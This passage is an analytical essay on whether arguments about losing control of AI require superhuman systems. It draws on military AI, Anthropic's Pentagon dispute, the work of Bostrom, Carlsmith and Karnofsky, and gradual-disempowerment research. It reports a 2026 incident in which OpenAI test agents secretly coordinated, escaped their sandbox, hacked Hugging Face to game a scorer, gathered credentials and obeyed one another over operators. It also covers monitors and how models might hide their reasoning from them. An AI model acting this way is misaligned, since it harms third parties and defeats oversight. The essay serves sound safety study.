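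Khlaaf and West's proposal is hard to apply. Starr's limit was for power stations, and nobody can simply transfer it to a weapon whose purpose is to kill. The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines acceptable risk for military systems, but engineers still need to know how often a system fails. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million representative trials without a failure. They might manage this for radar images, but not for nuclear crises, because there have been so few. By Khlaaf and West's reasoning, the lack of such evidence is a reason not to use the system. A military planner may answer that the present arrangement of officers and older computers lacks this evidence too.

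The military case for adopting AI rests partly on speed. A crew facing many incoming missiles may have no time to assess each one, and the Defense Science Board accepted that the Patriot's automatic design suited heavy missile attacks. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued in 2021 that defending against AI-enabled attacks without AI would invite disaster.

Machines may also make fewer errors than people who are tired or frightened. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Unlike the Patriot system, whose crews trusted it when it was wrong, the ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. But crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them. A navy investigation attributed the misreading partly to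 stress. Comparing AI with people is therefore relevant, despite Khlaaf and West's objection, because a commander has to choose between imperfect people and imperfect machines. The comparison must include rare and shared failures as well as average performance.

The fear of falling behind is the least convincing of these reasons when it is used to justify lower safety standards. A country that refuses useful AI could lose to one that adopts it, but AI that misidentifies targets or gives erratic advice may be no advantage, and Khlaaf and West warn that adversaries could exploit its weaknesses. The fear still makes the placement premise more plausible, because a government may deploy a system it does not fully trust if it expects its rivals to do the same.

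### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued publicly over the reliability of military AI. The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. Six months later it demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

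In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His argument is based on unreliability and does not mention superhuman AI. But the statement gives no failure rates, so readers cannot tell how far the systems fall short or when they would be good enough.

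The department replied mainly that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. Government lawyers added that the restrictions could leave the department unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. So both sides worried about dependability. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong target, and the government feared that it would refuse a legitimate task when troops were relying on it.

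In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on one designation because she found that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its views. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised military tasks. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation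 Upheld* (2026) explains.

Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Neither ruling decides whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

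On the same day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He complained that the company forbade the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the one Anthropic describes. He also said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March, after the designation, the department was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report repeated in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The placement premise therefore does not depend on a forecast about military support work, although nobody has shown that Claude has ever chosen and attacked targets on its own.

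### Whether a person in the loop can correct the AI

Governments often answer these worries by promising to keep a person "in the loop", so that a system cannot act until someone approves. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle for the United States and China. Under a US defence law passed the following month, AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

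Such promises deal with a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they do not prevent a leader from ordering a launch because of a false warning or bad advice from AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made a broader promise to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Even this does not guarantee that the person would notice an error.

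To correct a machine's error, people need time, a reason to doubt the machine and a way to check it. Petrov had all three. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and little independent information. In the shootdown of the F/A-18, people were in charge throughout, but they did not understand what their order would do. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

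Automation bias further weakens human approval as a safeguard, especially when an officer expects blame for overruling a correct warning. Asking a language model the same question several times would help expose errors it makes only some of the time, but not errors it makes every time. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a careful officer could have discovered that the advice was unstable by repeating the prompts.

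A better check uses evidence from a different machine. The US military looks for confirmation of a missile warning from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile in flight. Sunlight on clouds can mislead a satellite, but it does not produce a radar track. This check works however capable the AI is, provided that armed forces do not use the same model to interpret both kinds of data. If they did, one fault could produce both the false warning and its confirmation.

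## AI that works against its operators: how capable it must be

A misaligned AI system might resist correction, unlike a satellite that gives a false alarm, which does nothing to stop radar from exposing the error. Whether the AI system succeeded would depend on how capable it was compared with its operators. The case for needing superhuman AI is therefore strongest for this version of the loss-of-control argument.

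Defenders of the loss-of-control argument disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some base the argument on superintelligence, and others on AI that beats the best people at a few important tasks. Holden Karnofsky bases it on AI that is no more capable than people but exists in vast numbers.

### Superintelligence as the reason correction fails

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strong form its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Brundage (2015) explains in a review, the book first considers how people might come to build a superintelligence and then what would happen by default. The argument has four main steps:

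1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay in operation, to keep that goal and to acquire resources.
3. While the system is weak, it does best by cooperating, because people would shut it down if it misbehaved. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour later.
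4. Once the system is strong enough, it stops cooperating, and its lead in technology and planning may be so great that nobody can stop it.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies similar reasoning to current machine learning. MIRI, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, argues that developers "grow" AI systems through training and do not design them, so they can neither choose a system's goals precisely nor check which goals it has acquired. In its view, a system that can finish long, difficult projects must also be good at working around obstacles, including an engineer who wants to change its goal. MIRI grants that resistance to such changes may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people, but thinks it becomes an enormous problem when the AI is smarter.

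So even in the strong form, the deviation premise does not need superintelligence, because a system of any ability can have the wrong goal. MIRI needs superintelligence for the premises about correction and severity. It compares people facing a superintelligence to someone playing chess against Stockfish, who can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the off switch. MIRI replies that there are far more possible moves in the real world than on a chessboard. A superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work.

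If AI greatly exceeded people at everything, including strategy and deception, the correction premise would be hard to deny. But defending the premise this way requires a forecast that such AI will exist. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Chess programs, however, took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997. If AI stayed near human level for even a few years, people could study it and use it to improve their defences before they faced anything stronger.

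MIRI also says that behaving well until an opportunity arises is such an obvious strategy that even relatively unintelligent people can usually manage it. If so, one of the main reasons correction might fail doesn't depend on the AI outthinking everyone, which weakens the case for requiring superintelligence.

### Carlsmith's weaker conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set a lower requirement in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The AI systems he worries about meet three conditions:

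- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

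Only the first condition compares AI with people, and it requires AI that is superhuman at a task, which is much less than superintelligence. A system could meet it by being the world's best hacker, even if it were poor at chemistry. The condition is also stricter than the argument needs. An AI that only equalled the best human hacker would fail Carlsmith's test, but few companies could be confident of keeping a hacker that good out of their computers, so the correction premise would still be plausible.

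Carlsmith's argument also doesn't depend on AI improving itself rapidly. In a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini separate the problem of power-seeking from the claim that human-level AI will quickly lead to far more capable AI. Someone can accept that power-seeking is a problem without accepting that claim.

Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent); there are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent); safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use (40 per cent); some of them seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent); this grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40 per cent); and that is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). The product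 is about 5 per cent, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He gave permanent disempowerment only 40 per cent because he thought people would more likely than not contain even a trillion-dollar failure.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drops the requirement that AI beat the best people at anything. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Such a system would cost so much more to develop than to run that its developer could immediately run an enormous number of copies.

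The figures are in a footnote and draw on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used in training would therefore run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly equivalent to 320 million copies working for a year each. If the training also took a year, the same computers could run all of them at once. There would be about 6 per cent as many copies as there are working-age people in the world, and more than a hundred times as many as there are members of the US armed forces.

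The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky says he assumes a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run the AI, and ten times her central estimate of the training computation available in 2036. Both choices raise the number of copies. With 10²⁹ operations for training and 10¹⁵ a second for running, the developer would get 3.2 million copies. Karnofsky answers that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his, since they put human-level AI later and have it take more computation to train. The number of copies depends on the ratio of training computation to running computation, so there would be fewer copies of an AI that took less computation to train. At 10²⁷ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for running, there would be about 320,000, comparable to the staff of a very large company.

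Karnofsky treats each of these figures as only a starting point. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, so their number might reach billions.

In this post, he asks readers to suppose that the copies all coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and considers whether they would succeed. He doesn't argue that they would turn against people, so he is assuming the deviation premise and defending only the correction and severity premises.

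### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much smaller population of AI agents coordinated without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of this activity came from a model similar in scale to OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report says the company had trained the model behind most of the activity to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

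Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers, examined the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

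The agents did all this to get a passing score. Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work. But they had read about the test online and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

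This was misalignment as the loss-of-control argument defines it, because the agents pursued a score by means their operators had ruled out. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some also began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, but the attack was not a bid for power over people. The behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around them.

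The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents continued to break into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when the company began stopping the tests after a security alert. It connected them to the Hugging Face attack a day later, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data. The outside investigators did not look beyond 13 July, so the account of the final week comes only from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the 13 July cutoff to OpenAI.

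### Whether so many agents could act together

The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument may be his assumption that hundreds of millions of agents would coordinate. Large conspiracies among people tend to fail because somebody talks. If each of *N* agents has an independent probability *q* of exposing the plan, the probability that none of them does is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If *q* is one in a thousand, a group of 1,200 agents would keep its secret about 30 per cent of the time, and a group of 320 million would have no realistic chance of doing so. So larger groups are less likely to keep a secret, unless their members' decisions are linked. Copies of one model may well make linked decisions, because they have the same training and can respond to the same situation in the same way, which is also why shared faults threaten infrastructure.

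The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack. Agents divided the work among themselves, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

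But some agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Agents also ignored one another's requests to pause and interfered with one another's work. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Cooperation was also easier because the agents mostly had the same problem to solve, while copies doing millions of different jobs would have less in common.

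OpenAI describes a case in which an agent stopped because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Agents that accept orders from one another so readily are easy to recruit, but a defender might also find it easy to mislead them by posting false orders.

### Whether people could switch them off

Karnofsky accepts that people could hinder hostile AI by shutting down servers. In his scenario, copies of the AI first behave well while companies and governments put them to work everywhere. Meanwhile they obtain computers that nobody else will switch off, either by hiding what they are doing on a company's servers or by persuading people to rent servers for them. Bengio adds that unplugging an AI might fail because it could gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to react, or copy itself to other machines.

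But a large number of copies would be hard to hide. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 320 million copies would need 3.2 × 10²² operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so running the copies would take about 32 million H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A secret site with a thousand H100s could run only 10,000 copies. Newer chips do more work for the same power, which makes the copies easier to hide but doesn't solve the problem.

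An AI population on Karnofsky's scale would therefore have to run mostly on computers that people had provided and could see. It could avoid shutdown only if people did not realise what it was doing or were unwilling to give up its services. A far smaller, hidden group could still do great harm, but it would have to rely on skill, surprise or the use of other people's machines rather than on numbers.

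The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached even this stage, because they depended on OpenAI's computers and most stopped when their runs ended. They also made little effort to hide from people. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries that agents had created, but these were small, obvious tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the full report, says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A representative example of the worst cases was a harmful code change with a misleading description.

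OpenAI still took nearly two months to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that it could continue. In early July, the company took the affected service offline and rebuilt it. This happened to erase the messages, but agents had a new board by 8 July. The agents did not need to outwit anyone, because people who saw the evidence either did not understand it or did not tell the colleagues who could have acted on it.

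Cotra, one of the three investigators, found the incident much more alarming than its outcome might suggest. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she writes, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She expects the most advanced agents to be able to run secretly and persistently inside an AI company within about six months. They might then compromise the company's monitoring, recruit its newer models and gradually gain control of its work, while governments and armed forces come to depend on it.

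Her fraction has no clear scale, and the steps after the first are speculative. Her prediction also depends on the agents' ability to hide, which the July attack did not test because, as she says, the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. Agents that did try would have to stay hidden from security staff who were looking for them, so their ability relative to those staff would matter a great deal. Better security would make their task harder, but according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect it to be enough on its own.

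### AI on the defenders' side

People would also have AI to help them. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among many companies' systems is not reassuring if the systems side with one another against people. That is true if all the systems are misaligned and willing to cooperate, which is a much stronger assumption than that some of them are. Bengio agrees that a large and varied set of safe AI systems could help counter a dangerous one. He worries most about a sudden advance that leaves one developer's system far ahead of all the others, including those the defenders rely on.

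An AI that checks another AI's work doesn't always have to be as capable as the one it checks. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a programmer that might secretly insert flaws into its code. They checked its work using GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, and a small amount of expert human labour. Several of their methods caught much more sabotage than simple safeguards did. Detecting sabotage can be easier than devising it, just as an auditor may recognise a fraud that she could not have devised.

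OpenAI similarly says that its AI monitors would have alerted its security team to the July attack more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These monitors read the reasoning other models write as they work. OpenAI already had them but was not running them on these tests. The company is judging its own product in hindsight, but its claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The advantage would disappear if models learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. MIRI warns that developers could cause this by accident if they trained models to avoid such thoughts.

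The investigation shows how much defenders may come to depend on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days in OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes a careful person would not have made, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

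### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of many such incidents. Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had misconfigured those tests. Such cases are weaker evidence of misalignment. If a developer mistakenly connects a hacking test to the internet, an agent that attacks a real company may be following its instructions, but against the wrong target.

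The abilities that mattered most in these attacks were skill at finding software flaws, persistence and, at Hugging Face, communication between agents. Skilled human hackers have all three. OpenAI compares the agents to human attackers working together, and says defenders should no longer assume that the limited attention of individual people will limit an attack. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to broad control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Nobody has tested whether an elite human team could have done the same, so the incident does not establish that the agents were superhuman at hacking.

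### Whether a population of equals is superhuman

A defender of the word "superhuman" could object that Karnofsky's argument still involves superintelligence. Bostrom counts three forms of it: a mind that thinks better than ours, a mind like ours that works much faster, and a large number of lesser minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists today. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of coordinated copies might be an example of the third. MIRI's account of superintelligence starts from a similar minimum, a small nation of scientists who are no cleverer than brilliant humans but think ten thousand times as fast as normal and never stop work. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although MIRI admits that experiments and construction would slow them down.

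We should judge whether such a group is superhuman by comparing it with groups of people. China's workforce is more than twice as large as Karnofsky's 320 million copies, and nobody calls it superhuman. But a copy that never rests can work 168 hours a week. If a person works 40, 320 million copies would do the work of about 1.3 billion people. If they also thought ten times as fast, which Karnofsky does not assume, they would do the work of 13 billion people, more than all of humanity. A group of human-level copies can therefore become superhuman by growing or speeding up, without any copy becoming cleverer.

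How capable the AI must be for the argument to work depends on whom it has to defeat. To escape correction at first, it only has to get past the people watching it, who may be a few engineers on call. Agents at OpenAI did this for weeks without any proven superiority. To cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to prevail against everyone who later joined the effort to stop it, including governments and whatever AI still worked for them. The AI side would then need a decisive advantage over people acting together, though this could come from numbers, speed or control of weapons as well as from greater intelligence.

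Vallor's claim therefore holds in a limited form. People can argue that AI might work against its operators, and do serious damage before they stop it, without supposing that any system is superhuman. But arguing that it would permanently defeat humanity requires supposing that AI, at least collectively, would be better than people at something decisive.

### What Bengio's formula leaves out

Suppose someone fills in Bengio's 2023 formula with a probability of 0.5 for superhuman AI becoming affordable within ten years, 0.2 for deliberate misuse, 0.2 for dangerous misalignment and 0.5 for existing defences holding. The risk is then

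0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2)] × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.09.

Leaving out misuse, which is not a loss of control, reduces this 9 per cent to 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5).

Every probability in the formula except P(A) is conditional on superhuman AI, so the formula treats the risk of catastrophe as zero if AI does not become broadly superhuman within the ten years. A fuller estimate would add (1 − P(A)) × *r*, where *r* is the risk of catastrophe in that case. The catastrophe could come from a hostile population of AIs as capable as humans, from AI that is superhuman only at hacking, or from a malfunction in systems that many people depend on. If *r* were 0.02, a value invented for illustration, this would add 0.5 × 0.02, or one percentage point.

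Bengio adds that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of a thousand would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. With the figures above, misuse and misalignment would each fall to 0.0002 and the total to about 0.0001, 900 times smaller. The calculation assumes that the danger is proportional to the number of people who can use the system. That is reasonable for misuse but doubtful for misalignment, since one careful laboratory can still train a system with the wrong goals. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, and only a few of its staff had used it.

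## Losing control through dependence

In the third version of the loss-of-control argument, gradual dependence, people hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This can happen even if no system breaks down or works against its operators.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the loss of control through dependence the "erosion of control". It argues that companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Competing with AI-run businesses then requires more AI, and systems that began by writing emails end up running departments and supply chains. In this account, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and stopping the systems becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Governments go through the same process in defence, because an army without AI would lose to one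 that had it. Most of the paper is about superintelligence, but this passage does not rely on it. The passage is less than a page long and gives little evidence that the process will happen.

### What protects people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain the mechanism in much more detail. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. If AI does the work instead, that need disappears, and people's ability to steer these systems weakens too, because people whom nobody needs have little to bargain with.

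In the economy, the protection comes mainly from wages. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies profit by supplying those things. If companies replace workers with AI, more income goes to the owners of AI and less to households. Households then buy less, so companies turn to customers that still have money, such as other businesses run largely by AI. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that the danger had passed.

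States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue can give their citizens less say, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might carry out the order. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need AI to find out what their rights are.

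The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, and argue that there has been a limit to how harmful an ideology can become because it needs living followers. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep an idea circulating without such followers. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered an emotionally volatile character that called itself Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make another company's model behave much the same way. The harm was small, though, and the example falls far short of AI displacing human culture.

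A remedy in one area can create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, households can buy what they need again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Every AI system in this story may do exactly what its owner wants while the arrangement as a whole drifts away from what most people want. The deviation premise is therefore true of the arrangement, and making each system obedient would not prevent the drift.

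Whether the result is a catastrophe depends on how far the process goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. The researchers count even this as an enormous loss of human potential, though someone who cares mainly about living standards could disagree. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. That would plainly be a catastrophe, but it could happen only if governments kept enforcing those businesses' property rights while their own citizens starved.

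If a dictator or a few owners can still switch the systems off, most people have lost power, but humanity has not lost control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the further case where power passes to the AI systems themselves.

### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or its prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission does little harm by itself.

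Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public discussion nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Much of this is misuse, which falls outside the loss-of-control argument. But people in such a society might also fail to correct a faulty AI system, for reasons unrelated to how clever it is.

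In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He supports the second claim by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Frequent emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong, and rich people who can pay to avoid a problem have less reason to fix it.

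Bales describes one route to catastrophe, "systemic control loss", that closely resembles gradual disempowerment. He adds that AI might do harm while doing its job well, because it may work best when people give it a measurable target, such as GDP, that is only a rough guide to what they care about, such as wellbeing.

Bales wants to show only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He sets aside the good that AI might do, such as improving cyber defence, so he cannot say how likely the crisis is. He assumes that AI will equal or exceed people at many tasks. But he leaves out most of what makes superintelligence alarming by assuming, at least at first, that no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that AI agents do not have insatiable goals.

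He also argues that an AI system working against its operators could seize power with less ability if people had already put it in charge of most things and were too disorganised to notice or respond. A forecast that AI will be too weak to take over today's society may therefore not hold for a more dependent one.

### How good the AI has to be

The early steps do not require AI to outperform the best people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that although AI can't always match the best human work, people already use it widely for stories, pictures and analysis because it is cheap and can tailor what it produces. Bales expects organisations to hand over tasks wherever AI is cheaper or faster, even if it is no better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies AI risks along several dimensions and rates the competency involved in gradual loss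 of control as "variable".

A company might prefer an AI system that does a job worse than an employee if the system costs much less. Suppose an employee does work worth £60,000 a year and costs £50,000, so the company gains £10,000. An AI system does the job only 80 per cent as well, producing work worth £48,000, but costs £5,000, so the company gains £43,000. To match that gain, the employee would have to cost no more than £17,000. AI can therefore push down wages or replace workers even if it does the job less well than they do.

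This partly answers the objection that companies using mediocre AI would lose to competitors who kept their staff, since the competitor with human staff in the example makes less money. The objection is right when mistakes are expensive for the company. If the AI's errors cost it another £40,000 a year, its gain falls to £3,000 and it should hire people again. But other people may bear that cost instead, and Bales notes that this gives companies a stronger incentive to use error-prone AI.

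The objection does expose a tension in the argument. Competition forces reluctant companies to adopt AI only when AI is better value than people, and the same competition should drive out AI that is worse value. So if anyone were stuck with bad AI, the explanation would have to be something other than competition, such as the cost of switching or the absence of competitors.

The state may not need superhuman AI either. A ruler who wants to stop depending on soldiers' loyalty needs machines that can control a mostly unarmed crowd, which is easier than defeating a modern army. A ruler who also fears invasion needs machines that can do both.

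### An excellent system and a mediocre one

Public bodies often have no competitors, so comparing two hypothetical ones can show whether the AI's quality is what makes people lose control.

The first is a public health insurer that uses AI to decide which treatments to pay for. The AI is better than the best panels of doctors at predicting which treatments will help, so it is superhuman at this task, but nobody has lost control. The insurer keeps a panel that decides one case in twenty without AI, and once a year the panel takes over all the work for a week. When parliament asks the insurer to give more weight to mental illness, staff change the rules and the AI applies them within days.

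However, the insurer's position is less secure than it looks. The AI is usually right when it and the panel disagree, so a finance director could reasonably ask why the insurer pays doctors to make worse decisions, and abolish the panel. Keeping the people who could replace the AI becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

The second body is a land registry that uses AI to check property sales. The AI makes twice as many mistakes as the clerks it replaced, but it saves the registry £160 million a year. The extra mistakes cost buyers and sellers £220 million a year, none of which appears in the registry's budget, so the country is £60 million a year worse off. After twelve years the clerks have left, banks have built their lending around instant decisions, and only the supplier's software can read the records. Going back would disrupt house sales for two years and cost £900 million, which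 would take 15 years to recover, longer than any minister expects to stay in office.

The registry has lost more control than the insurer, although the registry's AI is much worse. This fits Jedlička's claim in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that technological lock-in often arises less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. Still, a government willing to spend £900 million could rebuild the registry, perhaps with clerks from countries that still train them. The loss would become permanent only if nearly every institution that could help had suffered a similar loss.

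### What happens to unused skills

People can stop depending on AI only if they can still do the work without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians were worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. The study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

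The fall was therefore six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The study was observational and compared two groups of different patients. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in total after AI arrived, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would last, and the study did not test whether practice would reverse it.

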